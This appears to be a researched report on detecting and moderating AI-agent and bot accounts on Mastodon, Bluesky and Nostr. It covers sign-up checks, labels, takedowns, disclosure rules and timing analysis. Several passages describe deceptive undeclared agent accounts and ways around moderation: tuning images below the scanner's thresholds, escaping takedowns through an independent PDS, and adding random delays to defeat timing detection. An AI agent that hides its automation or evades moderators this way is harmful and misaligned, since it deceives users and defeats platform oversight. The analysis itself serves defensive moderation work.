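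To get approved, real newcomers have to wait, sometimes behind many spam applications, and tell strangers about themselves. On a server like woof.group, that can include details of their sex lives. Some will give up and join a large server with open sign-up instead.

Administrators who can't keep up may stop accepting public sign-ups. Spiegel accepts none, and has seen other servers that admit people only by invitation. That works well for a group of friends, but someone who doesn't already know a member can't join. Kingsbury worried most about people in that position, such as those who are closeted or live far from anyone like them. He had the same worry about vouching schemes.

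Captchas take less work for moderators than reading each application. Masto.host's *Testing custom code to fight spam registration on Mastodon* calls them an ugly solution because they shift the burden of spam onto ordinary users and cause accessibility problems. A captcha that doesn't depend on an outside company also needs constant work to stay ahead of the bots. Disabled people are then the most likely to fail the test, while an agent's deployer only has to help it through once.

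### Charging for membership

CoSocial, a Canadian server, asks for $50 a year. A supporter of the fee argued that no spam business could survive it and that a much smaller amount would probably be enough. At $50 each, the 59 Boom registrations at hear-me.social would have cost their author nearly $3,000 for one working day on one server.

In a separate discussion, a fediverse user objected that spammers often have easier access to short-term money than ordinary people. They can buy stolen card numbers and don't care if the bank later reverses the charge. This is a serious problem for a server, which might have to deal with the refunds. The objection matters less for a business that advertises under its own name.

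A fee stops bulk registration better than it stops a single agent. A deployer who already pays for a model and a machine to run an agent may not mind another $50. At toot.wales, jaz had heard that some agents have access to money, and presented the $100 charge as a way to cover the cost of dealing with them. This aim differs from keeping agents out, and an agent that pays has met the condition.

For a person, $50 a year is a real barrier, especially in a poorer country or without a bank card. Paying also tends to reveal the applicant's legal name to somebody, which a closeted applicant may not be able to risk. But fees are the only defense here that brings in money, and the servers in the IFTAS survey had a combined shortfall of about €48,000 a month.

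### Scoring sign-ups across servers

Administrators discovered the mrfr accounts because they happened to compare notes. A shared service could automatically detect when the same name or web link appears in applications across the network. After the 2024 attacks, IFTAS called for better ways to review new accounts and mentioned a project to let outside services connect to fediverse servers.

Fediponics (2026), a service that was demonstrated publicly on October 6, 2026, scores every new sign-up, tries to catch bots before they post and passes warnings between servers. Testers had already found some use for it during the Boom wave, when they could set it to suspend accounts whose details matched a list of keywords. Downes (2026) wrote in *Fediponics* that he had heard good things about the service but hadn't tried it. He noticed that its public code page seemed to be gone, although the company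 was advertising that anyone could read the code that scored their sign-ups.

Neither of them gives an error rate, which is the number that matters for newcomers. Crude filters catch innocent people in predictable ways. A person with the initials B.P. might have had their application held up in September, and Jerry's rule against aiohttp, which he hoped would be temporary, would also have blocked any honest app that used it. These are small annoyances on one server, but if servers share suspicion scores, a newcomer misjudged on one could be turned away from many, perhaps without learning that a score was involved. Mastodon's appeals wouldn't help, because they are for users who already have an account.

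Shared scoring still looks like the most promising of these defenses, partly because most of the servers' staff want it and it saves volunteers' time. Its value depends heavily on whether servers refuse applicants with low scores or just have a moderator look at them more closely.

### Letting software moderate

Some administrators automate decisions after sign-up instead. chaos.social's *Automated spam moderation* (2025) describes a script that suspends an account when enough people have reported it for spam and it also matches a known pattern, such as a phrase from earlier scams or the same post repeated over and over. Reports from the server's own users count for more. Requiring both conditions protects newcomers if a hostile group reports them or if they innocently repeat a post. But the patterns come from months of cleaning up spam by hand, so they may miss an AI agent that words every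 post differently.

A language model could judge posts that match no fixed pattern, and could read applications at any hour. Matias's point about moderators' mental health is a strong argument for using a model on violent or abusive material, but a weaker one for using it at sign-up, where the question is whether a person wrote two polite sentences. If a careful moderator looking for machine prose can't tell, such a short text contains little evidence for a model to use either.

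Users have objected to the idea on other grounds. In May 2026 a fediverse user raised a series of questions about moderation tools that send people's comments to OpenAI for assessment:

- How long does the server keep the assessment, and can the person see it or have it deleted?
- Does OpenAI train its models on the comments?
- Will people speak less freely if they know that software is profiling their politics?
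- Where does ordinary help for moderators end and political profiling begin?

The writer also mentioned the environmental impact of language models. Because nobody can enforce an answer across the fediverse, the hope was that discussion would produce shared expectations and that people would then choose servers based on them. But choosing a server offers limited protection because posts spread to other servers. A server that uses these tools can still assess posts from someone whose own server has pledged not to use them.

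The loss of privacy could be worst for applicants. A person applying to woof.group tells a few volunteers about their sexuality, and would have good reason to object if the server passed that on to an AI company. An administrator could avoid this by running an open-weight model on the server's own machine, but that costs money, and most servers already run at a loss.

### Accounts that no application would stop

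Sign-up checks screen only new accounts, but in October 2026 spammers began taking over old ones. IFTAS's *"share.google" Spam* (2026) describes hijacked accounts that each mentioned 30 to 40 people next to a disguised link, which reportedly led to malware. The administrator of infosec.exchange suspended hundreds of these accounts within 48 hours, only two of them on his own server. He thought the attacker was using passwords stolen by malware on people's computers. In response, he scrambled the password of every account that had been inactive for six months, so returning users have to reset theirs.

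Watching what new users post doesn't always help either. Post-X Society, a Dutch organization, set up an AT Protocol server with open registration as a trap, and attracted 223 fake accounts in two months. Its *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) reports that they posted nothing. They followed an average of about 36 other accounts each, often the same ones, to make those accounts look popular. New arrivals rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November. There is no indication that these were AI agents, and they hardly needed to be, since they only followed other accounts.

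IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) warns that Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored propaganda operation that IFTAS had tracked on the fediverse for over a year, moved its account creation to the AT Protocol in November. It is registering accounts on PDSs that are open to anyone and may be unmonitored. It aims to spread thousands of copies of the same post so that language models take in large amounts of pro-Russian text. Hiding the posts from human readers would do little to prevent that if crawlers collecting text for the models can still fetch them.

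## How do Bluesky's labelers work, and who relies on them?

The usual response to an active unwanted account on the AT Protocol is to label the account or its posts. Bluesky's moderation service applied 18.3 million labels in 2025. Anyone can set up a labeler, and readers can use it alongside Bluesky's.

### What is in a label?

Suppose Ana is an AI agent that advertises a cryptocurrency in replies to strangers, and a labeler marks one reply as spam. The label is a small record, separate from the post. AT Protocol's *Labels*, the official specification, defines nine fields:

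| Field | What it holds | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| ver | Version of the label format | 1 |
| src | Who issued the label | The labeler's permanent identifier |
| uri | What the label marks | The address of Ana's reply |
| cid (optional) | Fingerprint of one version of the content | The reply as first posted |
| val | The label's value, a short piece of text | spam |
| neg (optional) | Whether this label withdraws an earlier one | Left out |
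| cts | When the labeler created it | Date and time |
| exp (optional) | When it stops being valid | Left out |
| sig | The labeler's signature | A string of bytes |

The labeler signs a hash of the other fields, much as a Nostr app signs a post. An AppView that receives the label checks the signature against the labeler's public key, so nobody can forge a label in another labeler's name. The signature doesn't prove that the label is right or that its timestamp is accurate, since the labeler fills in the time.

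The labeler can take the label back by publishing a second one with the same source, subject and value, a later time, and "neg" set to true. This cancels the first label but doesn't mean the reply wasn't spam.

The label format has no field for a reason or evidence, and the specification strongly discourages values that express a score or degree of confidence. A labeler that considers an account 70% likely to be an AI agent has to label it as one, leave it unlabeled, or define a vaguer label such as "possible-agent". Most values describe the content, but those that begin with an exclamation mark, such as "!hide", tell software what to do with it without giving a reason.

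### From a report to a hidden post

Ben sees Ana's reply and reports it. He chooses which of his labelers receives the report, which other users can't see. Labelers don't have to accept reports, and they can decide however they like, for instance by using volunteers, a vote or an AI model. When Bluesky opened labeling to everyone in March 2024, it also released Ozone, the software its own moderators use, so that other teams could run it.

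If the labeler's staff agree with Ben, they publish the label. The label may then hide the reply from another reader, Carla, depending on her app, the AppView and her settings.

Carla's app sends the AppView a list of the labelers whose labels count for her. According to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, the list can hold ten labelers and Bluesky's app always includes the company's own, so Carla can pick up to nine others. If she hasn't picked the labeler that labeled Ana's reply, she sees the reply as usual.

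The AppView leaves out labels that have expired or that the labeler has withdrawn. An AppView's operators can also refuse a labeler altogether. Newbold explains that the AppView's response still lists the labelers it used, so the app can detect the refusal.

In her settings, Carla can choose for each label whether to hide the post, see a warning or ignore the label. If she has never changed these settings, the app uses the default that the labeler recommends. Bluesky's service recommends hiding posts labeled "spam" or "rude", and putting a warning on "intolerant" ones. Carla can't override a few labels. For example, Bluesky's app covers a post labeled "!hide" with a notice that she can't click through.

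A labeler can also mark Ana's whole account, which affects everything it posts. A label on the profile alone blurs, at most, the profile picture and banner.

### How does a takedown differ from a label?

A labeled post normally still reaches the reader's app, but a takedown keeps it out of the data that the app receives.

Bluesky can remove a post in two ways. Its labeler can issue a "!takedown" label, which makes the AppView remove the post for every app that requests such removals. Or the staff who run the AppView can withhold the post from every app that uses it. A reader can get around the first by switching to an app that doesn't request removals, but getting around the second requires a different AppView.

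Newbold uses spam to illustrate when each measure is appropriate. A few unwanted promotional posts might get a label, which readers can easily override if the software made a mistake. If there are more, the account's PDS or the AppView could take the account down. If the spam is heavy enough to burden the network, AT relay operators may also stop forwarding the account's data.

Bluesky (2026) counted 14.2 million labels for adult content in 2025 but fewer than 2,000 takedowns for it, because it allows such content if readers can avoid it. It removed about 2.45 million items in all, including 2.08 million accounts. Most removals were for breaking its rules on authenticity, which cover spam networks, impersonation and people who return after a ban.

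Software makes some of these decisions alone, and automated takedowns are nearly always permanent. In 2025, Bluesky's software also put a temporary "needs-review" label on about 370,000 accounts suspected of large-scale abuse, which stayed in place until moderators could look at them.

### How well does Bluesky's own service work?

Bluesky's labels are public, so outsiders can check its moderation in a way they can't check X's. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the labels the service issued in 2025 and retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million of them. About 90% of these labels were "porn" or "sexual".

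To estimate how much of the labeling was automated, the researchers measured the time between each post and its label. They assumed that labels applied in bulk within seconds were automatic. The company's figures largely match their estimate, with 95.34% of all labels automated.

| Label | Posts in the study | Median delay | Share applied by hand, according to Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| porn | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 1% |
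| sexual | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 3% |
| spam | 78,077 | 1.7 seconds | 1% |
| !takedown | 214,079 | 8.5 hours | Not given |
| rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 100% |
| threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 100% |
| intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 100% |

Most of the fast labels come from image scanning. Bluesky sends every image and video to a company called Hive, whose software scores it for things like nudity and blood. Fixed rules then turn high scores into labels. One rule applies "self-harm" when the matching score is at least 0.96.

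The image scanner has nothing to examine when an AI agent posts only text. Such an agent is more likely to encounter Bluesky's spam filters, which look for patterns of behavior, or a moderator responding to a report. Users filed 2.49 million reports of spam in 2025 but only about 63,000 of bot accounts. The bot figure is probably low because Bluesky introduced its more detailed reporting categories late in the year.

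Even an agent that posts images could learn to avoid the scanner. Bluesky published its rules in 2024, and Singh and colleagues used them with Hive's public service to reproduce 311 of 336 labeling decisions. A deployer could run the same test on an image before posting it, then alter the image until its score fell below the threshold.

To measure accuracy, members of the research team judged 1,000 labeled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Overall accuracy is probably higher, because the sample included nearly equal numbers of nine kinds of label. The team agreed with all 111 "porn" labels, which are the most common in practice, but with only about half of the 112 "rude" ones. They also saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have read. The sample included no spam labels, so we don't know how often honest accounts receive them.

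The team then judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, six of which Bluesky had labeled. With so few harmful posts, the true share Bluesky labels could be anywhere from about a tenth to two fifths. All six had automated labels, and Bluesky had labeled none of the 17 harmful posts that would have needed a person's judgment. Moderators mostly see what users report, so a harmful post that nobody reports is likely to stay unlabeled.

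The researchers also used software to sort the labeled posts by theme. Many posts labeled "threat" wished death on politicians and other public figures, and many labeled "graphic-media" showed civilians killed or injured in Gaza and Ukraine. One group under "self-harm" contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had shared it to protest the erasure of that history, but the scanner apparently detected the wounds without accounting for why they were shown.

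People can appeal such mistakes, and 267,509 users submitted at least one appeal in 2025. A person at Bluesky reviews every appeal. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 withdrawn labels on posts, and found that the median time from posting to withdrawal was 21 hours for "self-harm" but about a month and a half for "spam". Some of that time may have passed before the post's author noticed the label. Still, few people will be reading a post by the time Bluesky withdraws its "spam" label.

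Users have also had trouble finding out what happened to a report or an appeal. In October 2026, Bluesky began testing an inbox where they can track their reports and any strikes against their account, according to *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* (Campbell, 2026).

### Labels that apply in one country

Bluesky also runs separate labelers for Germany, Turkey, Brazil, India and Russia to comply with legal demands there. Its app applies them automatically to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't change the settings.

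Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky's country-specific labelers issued few labels in 2025. Germany's issued 68, nearly all on posts. Turkey's issued 31, of which 25 hid entire accounts, and Brazil's issued 16. India's and Russia's issued none. Some German labels were applied nearly a year after the post, which suggests that Bluesky was responding to requests rather than looking for violations itself.

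The article *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* explains that when one of these labelers hides a post, everyone who isn't subscribed to that labeler can still see it. That includes people in other countries, and should also include local people whose app doesn't request the labeler. This is milder censorship than deleting the post worldwide, but readers who use only Bluesky's app can't opt out.

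### Who uses the independent labelers?

Bluesky argues that others should be able to publish labels because a single company may serve some users badly, and because the same person may not have both the skill to run a server and the knowledge to moderate a particular community. Separate labelers also let users change who moderates for them without losing their friends or followers.

People took up the offer quickly. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* found 62 registered labelers by May 2024, less than two months after the opening, although only 36 had issued a label. These were the busiest independent ones:

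| Labeler | What it marked | Labels | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Accessibility / Alt Text Labeler | Images with missing or poor descriptions | 1,360,224 | 99 |
| XBlock Screenshot Labeler | Screenshots from other sites | 76,599 | 301 |
| No GIFS Please | Animated images | 73,875 | 88 |
| AI Imagery Labeler | Posts about AI images, found by hashtag | 56,517 | 546 |
| ff14labeler | Spoilers for the game Final Fantasy 14 | 10,024 | 15 |

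*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 307 labelers were active by April 2025. Independent labelers had produced 34.5 million labels in total, compared with 12.3 million from Bluesky.

These totals exaggerate how much people rely on independent labelers. A program can label a million images for missing descriptions even if hardly anyone has asked to see the labels. Subscriptions are private, so the likes in the table are only a rough guide to popularity, but they are very low for a network that already had more than five million users.

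Independent labelers also did not compete much with each other in 2024. Only about 3% of labeled items had labels from more than one service, and nine items had the same label from different services. The labelers mostly added something Bluesky didn't offer, so a user who disliked how Bluesky handled threats, for example, probably could not have found several alternatives to compare.

Subscriptions to blocklists, another Bluesky tool, are public, so they give a better idea of how many people choose extra moderation. Anyone can compile a list of accounts, and subscribers block everyone on it, including accounts the compiler adds later. Sokoto and colleagues found that 2.52% of users subscribed to at least one list. "Bots" and "spam" were among the most common words in the lists' descriptions.

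Control over these lists was also concentrated. The 100 most popular had about two thirds of all subscribers, and 79 people had created them. One creator's mistake could therefore hide an innocent person from a very large audience. As possible evidence of such mistakes, the researchers note that 31.7% of listed accounts had never posted. Some of those accounts may have belonged on the lists, though, since the fake accounts that Post-X Society caught had never posted either.

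### Who pays for labeling?

Starting a labeler is fairly easy. In *content moderation*, White describes setting one up to mark cryptocurrency spam and calls the guide "pretty straightforward". It is harder to keep reading reports and answering complaints for years, usually without pay.

In May 2024, Bluesky announced grants for independent labelers (*Labeling Services Microgrants*, 2024). Each approved labeler would get $500 from a total of $10,000 and could apply for $5,000 in Amazon cloud credit. The first three recipients were XBlock, which labels screenshots; News Detective, a fact-checking project; and Aegis, a volunteer service mainly for LGBTQIA+ and marginalized users. Bluesky was no longer taking applications in 2025.

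Aegis closed the month after the announcement. According to *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024), users had criticized its moderators' alleged behavior and some of their labels, and the team decided it had lost the community's trust. Another large moderation labeler closed the same month. IFTAS has also discontinued its Bluesky labeler and several of its fediverse services.

More money might not have saved Aegis, since its problem was trust. But $500 doesn't pay for many hours of careful moderation, and a tired volunteer handling disputes alone is more likely to make mistakes that lose trust.

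Newbold wants the companies behind client apps to help fund moderation. He expects apps to be the easiest part of the network to make money from, through payments or advertising, and moderation services the hardest to sustain, financially and in human terms. He particularly wants to avoid a popular commercial app that profits from the network, perhaps adds harmful features, and leaves others to deal with the resulting problems. Volunteer and nonprofit apps would not have to contribute, but he expects them to choose sensible default settings.

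It seems fair for an app's owner to pay for moderation, because the app's users benefit from it and the owner earns money from those users. But nothing in the protocol requires owners to pay. Most labels are public, so a company can use them for free, including the ones Bluesky pays its staff to produce. Newbold mentions that a labeler could restrict its labels to services that contribute. That would give apps a reason to pay, but it would also prevent the kind of outside check that Singh and colleagues carried out. A labeler with one main funder might also hesitate to label that funder's best customers.

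### What happens to an agent with a label?

If a labeler marks Ana's account as spam, subscribers who hide spam stop seeing its posts, but everyone else still sees them. The independent labeler Shadowbanner states in its policy that it can't suspend accounts or take down posts, and that anyone who doesn't subscribe can still view them. The agent's program keeps running and can keep posting. Since labels are usually public, it could look up its own label and open a new account.

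Labels are even less effective against agents that don't post. A label could hide Post-X Society's fake accounts from a list of followers, but Bluesky's documentation describes no effect on the follower count, which the accounts were meant to inflate.

A takedown by Bluesky goes further, because if the company hosts Ana's account, it can close the account for every app on the network. The agent then has to open a new account or move the old one to another PDS. Bluesky permanently removed 14,659 accounts in 2025 for evading earlier bans, so it catches some of those who return, though presumably not all.

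If Ana's account is on an independent PDS, only whoever runs that PDS can close it, which is why Post-X Society had more power over its fake accounts than Bluesky did. But Bluesky can still hide the account in its own app and in any other app that relies on its AppView. Newbold thinks an AppView should probably also refuse requests from an account with a "!takedown" label. The agent couldn't then read the network through Bluesky's AppView, though it could still collect public posts from an AT relay.

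The same limit applies to accounts on other protocols. Bluesky reports that suspected influence operations ran accounts elsewhere and used bridges to copy their posts to Bluesky. It could act on the copies but not on the original accounts.

A new feature called spaces allows firmer control, but only inside a group. Each space has an authority that controls access and can expel accounts, according to AT Protocol's *Moderation in Spaces* (November 2026). Labels in a space stay within it, because a public label would reveal something about a private conversation. An expelled agent would lose access to the group but keep its account and its access to the rest of the network.

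An agent needs its own PDS to escape Bluesky's takedown completely, and its readers need an app that uses another AppView and another AT relay. This has been possible since mid-2025, when *Bluesky Report* described the first people using the network without any of Bluesky's infrastructure. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* don't apply in other companies' apps, which set their own terms.

The agent would lose most of its audience, though, and some apps that seem independent still need Bluesky. In April 2026 an attack took Bluesky offline for over 13 hours. Leaflet, another app on the protocol, kept working, but Red Dwarf failed too, even though its makers advertise that it needs no AppView. Nighthaven (2026) concludes in *AppView-less Does Not Mean Decentralized* that people's data has become independent of the company faster than their view of the network has. For now, an agent that Bluesky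 has taken down can fairly easily keep its posts online, but few people are likely to see them.

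## Do automated accounts declare themselves, and can the others be found?

The simplest way to detect an AI agent is for its deployer to declare it. The deployer knows whether software writes the posts, while labelers have to judge the account from the outside. Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr each have an automation label, a public mark with which an account declares that software runs it.

On Mastodon, an account's owner can tick a box in the profile settings to add the label "Automated" to the profile. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes this as good manners for any account that no person monitors. It treats the label as a sign of a good bot, because bad bots usually try to hide what they are.

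Bluesky introduced its bot label in March 2026, and users can filter out accounts that carry it. AT Protocol's official tutorial, *Build an Agent*, recommends the label as best practice and supplies a short function that writes "bot" into the account's profile. Since the label is part of the profile, the owner can change or delete it at any time. According to astral100, an AI agent that writes about bots on Bluesky, developers could add similar labels before March 2026, but Bluesky's app didn't show them unless a labeler picked them up.

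A Nostr profile can include an optional "bot" field, which the holder of the secret key sets and apps are free to ignore.

None of these networks checks automatically whether a label is accurate or missing, but some Mastodon servers have their own rules. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* requires bots to tick the box that labels them as automated and get verified by the server. The server may limit or suspend accounts that break its rules. In December 2025, after a few new accounts had posted automatically and often, datasci.social's *Clarifying the spam rule* required bots to ask permission, tick the box and post at most once a day. The server has since banned bots.

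The labels also don't identify the deployer. Developers on the AT Protocol have discussed a scheme in which an agent's profile would name a responsible person's account. A labeler would message that person and, if they replied, publish a label confirming that someone is responsible for the agent.

### Disclosure under EU law

In the European Union, some disclosure is now a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what. Three of the duties matter for social networks:

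- A provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. People must learn this by the first interaction, unless it is obvious.
- A provider must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that the system generates.
- A deployer must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

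The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI covers AI agents but not simple rule-based programs, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. An agent that replies to strangers therefore has to disclose that it is AI, but a bot that fills earthquake readings into a fixed sentence probably doesn't. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to start marking the systems' output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

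Suppose a company sells an AI agent, and a customer uses it to run Ana's account on Bluesky. The company has to build in the disclosure. A business customer also has a deployer's duties, but someone who runs Ana as a hobby doesn't, because the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist who builds an agent from parts is a harder case, since an individual can also be a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

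The Act doesn't require the networks to check any of this. According to the European Commission, hosts and platforms that only pass on other people's AI content are not deployers and are not liable under the Act, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks.

Article 50 gives an identifiable company with revenue a good reason to make its agents declare that they are automated. It is a much weaker deterrent to people who run agents anonymously, because an authority has to find them before it can fine them.

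### How many Bluesky agents use the label?

astral100 reported in 2026 that roughly 59% of the agents it had tracked on Bluesky used the bot label. It runs on Anthropic's model Claude and carries the label itself. It is also building its own labeler, and acknowledges that this gives it an interest in arguing that the existing label isn't enough.

The post doesn't say how many agents astral100 tracked, over what period or how it found them. Labeled agents are easier to find, so a tracker can overstate how many agents use the label. Suppose there are 1,000 agents on the network and 300 use the label. A tracker that finds 90% of the labeled agents (270) and 27% of the other 700 (189) will report that 59% of the agents it found use the label, almost twice the true share.

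astral100 also uses the number in two ways. It first gives 59% as the share of agents with a label, then as the share that have a label, interact only when invited and provide something of value. These can't both be right, since one of its own examples is a labeled account that pesters people. The figure is best read as one observer's impression that many agents declare themselves and many don't.

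In May 2026 a Bluesky user documented a group of accounts that posed as friends, among them a nurse with a cat and a co-parenting father who liked hiking. They chatted with each other about everyday things, and none had a bot label. Their pictures contained typical AI mistakes, such as misshapen utensils and an empty nurse's uniform sitting upright. One of the accounts sold AI-generated books on Amazon, and astral100 concludes that the others were there to make the books' author look popular. The pictures alone don't prove that software ran the accounts, since people post AI images too, but selling books is a plausible motive for hiding automation.

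Curation Lab was correctly labeled as a bot but was still a nuisance. It searched for art hashtags and posted a formulaic critique every two minutes, including advice that the lighting in Gisèle Freund's portrait of Frida Kahlo "could be more dramatic". Its website sold passes to a collection of digital tokens. Readers who filter bots could avoid it, but the artists it criticized hadn't invited its replies, which went against Bluesky's advice to developers that bots should interact only with people who have tagged them.

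A third account, ComradeClaw, posted about worker cooperatives and described itself as an autonomous bot in its profile text, but lacked the label. Anyone who opens the profile can see that it is a bot, but a filter that checks only for the label will miss it. This is the easiest of the three cases to fix, because the deployer may not know that the label exists.

### Do labels expose only the honest?

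Soon after Bluesky introduced the label, a user called surfdude29 asked several suspected bots to add it. astral100 reports that Askew-AI did so within hours, but Promptslinger and alexavee.me didn't. Promptslinger continued to post about 142 replies a day, and alexavee.me had more than 5,000 followers. Bluesky had taken no action against either account.

Around the same time, Bluesky suspended Amebo, a labeled bot that answered questions at a conference for AT Protocol developers, overnight on its first day. Its creator appealed, got no response and had to set up a second account, although Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report* says people review all appeals. Bluesky later restored the original account. astral100 argues that the label makes honest bots easy targets while deceptive ones grow undisturbed.

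One suspension with no stated reason is weak evidence for that. A new account that suddenly answers many people can look like spam whether or not it is labeled. astral100 also mentions a group that runs 82 openly declared AI accounts and says they are among the most likely to attract enforcement, but it doesn't report that Bluesky suspended any of them. Bluesky also bans undeclared accounts. By late November it had banned 167 of the 223 fake accounts that Post-X Society caught on its server.

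The argument is stronger for mastodon.social, where Andy's bot label helped get it suspended. Banning AI accounts gives every deployer a reason not to label theirs as bots. Servers can encourage labelling by accepting declared bots under certain conditions, as Hachyderm does.

Making the label compulsory might not help. In *Toward a Voluntary Disclosure Spec*, astral100 argues that spam bots would lie or open new accounts, so the burden would fall on agents with a reputation to lose. But a compulsory label would simplify enforcement, since moderators could act against an unlabeled bot without deciding whether its posts were harmful. In its post about Amebo, astral100 itself suggests penalties for unlabeled accounts that turn out to be automated, such as showing their posts to fewer people.

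*AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto* proposes a more detailed voluntary declaration. It acknowledges that bad actors can get around the declaration and aims only to let trustworthy agents set themselves apart. Moderators could then set the declared accounts aside and search for bots among the rest. Whether this helps depends on how well they can detect bots that hide.

### Setting a trap

Post-X Society ran an open PDS as a trap, so it could see every account that signed up and everyone those accounts followed. Each account name was a first name with a few extra letters and digits, such as "claricejqg9351". The accounts never posted, so searching for suspicious text would not have found them.

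The fake accounts followed several impersonators, including one posing as the American political commentator Ron Filipkowski and another as a Texas senator. They also followed a supposed account recovery expert who replied to people who said they had been hacked and invited them to send a private message. A few thousand followers make such an account more convincing. Post-X Society doesn't establish whether the people behind these accounts paid for their followers. Having fake followers doesn't prove anything about an account, because someone else may have sent them.

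A trap works best against accounts made in bulk by someone who uses whatever open server they can find. It rarely flags ordinary users by mistake, because they have little reason to join an unknown server. But it can't detect an agent whose deployer pays for a private PDS or signs up with Bluesky directly.

### Looking at when accounts post

The timing of an account's activity can reveal automated accounts that no trap has caught. To study this, surfdude29 downloaded the full public records of the two accounts that had refused the label.

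In 58% of Promptslinger's 3,265 posts, the account liked someone's post, followed them and replied within the same second. A person can't do that by hand. Many of alexavee.me's posts appeared between six and ten seconds past the minute, which would fit a timer starting a program on the minute and a language model taking a few seconds to write. The account also posted 48 times between 2 and 4 a.m. in its claimed time zone and contradicted itself about its life. Some of this evidence would be weak alone, since people post at night, but together it makes a good case for automation.

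In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to analyze timing at scale to learn which agents on Moltbook were acting by themselves and which had a person telling them what to post. Moltbook is a centrally run forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and became famous when agents there seemed to discuss their own consciousness and start a religion.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and human intervention should make them less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours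 have the same average but give a value well above 1.

Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced:

| Group | Share of the 9,838 accounts that Li could classify |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

None of the six stories that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous account. The method could not classify the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times.

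Li had no list of which accounts were autonomous and which were directed by people, so the main check on the method came from an outage. After a security breach took Moltbook offline, deployers had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who were actively directing their agents came back first.

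This check has serious problems. An earlier version of Li's paper also gives the 36.9% figure, but the newer version puts the overall share at 54.8%, which makes the contrast much smaller. The newer version also attributes a rise in autonomous accounts after the restart to scheduled agents, which needed no reconnecting and returned before people did. This contradicts the first explanation. The reported autonomous share fell from 26.5% to 15.3% in the five days between the two versions, after Li added more days of data and stopped counting comments. The method is reasonable in principle, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

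Even a perfect version would only separate agents on a timer from agents that a person is directing, while Bluesky's moderators need to separate agents from people. The agent in the AT Protocol tutorial checks for mentions every minute and replies to them, so its posts are about as irregular as the mentions. A newspaper that schedules its posts would look more automated than this agent. A deployer can also hide a regular schedule by adding random delays, which takes a line or two of code.

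Timing works better for finding accounts that act together. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's initial data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to a single controller, though the timing can't identify that person.

The best evidence about who controlled Moltbook's agents came from the breach. According to Li, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Moltbook had this information because every agent registered in one place. Nobody has such a record for the whole fediverse, AT Protocol or Nostr.

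### Why text alone isn't enough

In December 2024 someone began running bots on Bluesky that replied to strangers with polite disagreement. Willison, in *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky*, quotes a leaked part of one bot's instructions, which were to write a clear and respectful disagreement in under 300 characters. A person could easily have written any of the replies, so a moderator would have needed to see many of them to notice the pattern.

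Li also searched Moltbook posts for signs such as promotional language and phrases that suggest an assigned task. In the earlier version of the paper, accounts with irregular timing scored higher on these signs. The newer version used a simpler word search on more posts and found no significant link. The four accounts that commented together would also have been hard to find by looking for repetition, because their comments were more varied than a typical account's.

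Habits of wording can help identify automated accounts when there is a lot of text. Promptslinger used "wait" 218 times and "tbh" 155 times. But many people write like that, and a deployer can tell the model to avoid such habits.

### How rare bots defeat a good detector

Suppose that 2% of accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of people. These error rates are an example, but they would be good for a difficult task. Among 10,000 accounts, the detector flags 180 of the 200 bots and 490 of the 9,800 people, so only about 27% of the 670 flagged accounts are bots.

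In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are bots, *d* the share of bots that the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged accounts that are bots = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on how common bots are. Bono, La Cava and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Decentralized Moderation on Mastodon*, cite older estimates of about 5% on Mastodon and 15% on Twitter. The table applies the same detector to 10,000 accounts in each case:

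| Where the detector is used | Bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% are bots | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| The same, after removing the 59% of bots that declare themselves | 82 | 74 | 490 | 13% |
| 5% are bots | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 15% are bots | 1,500 | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |

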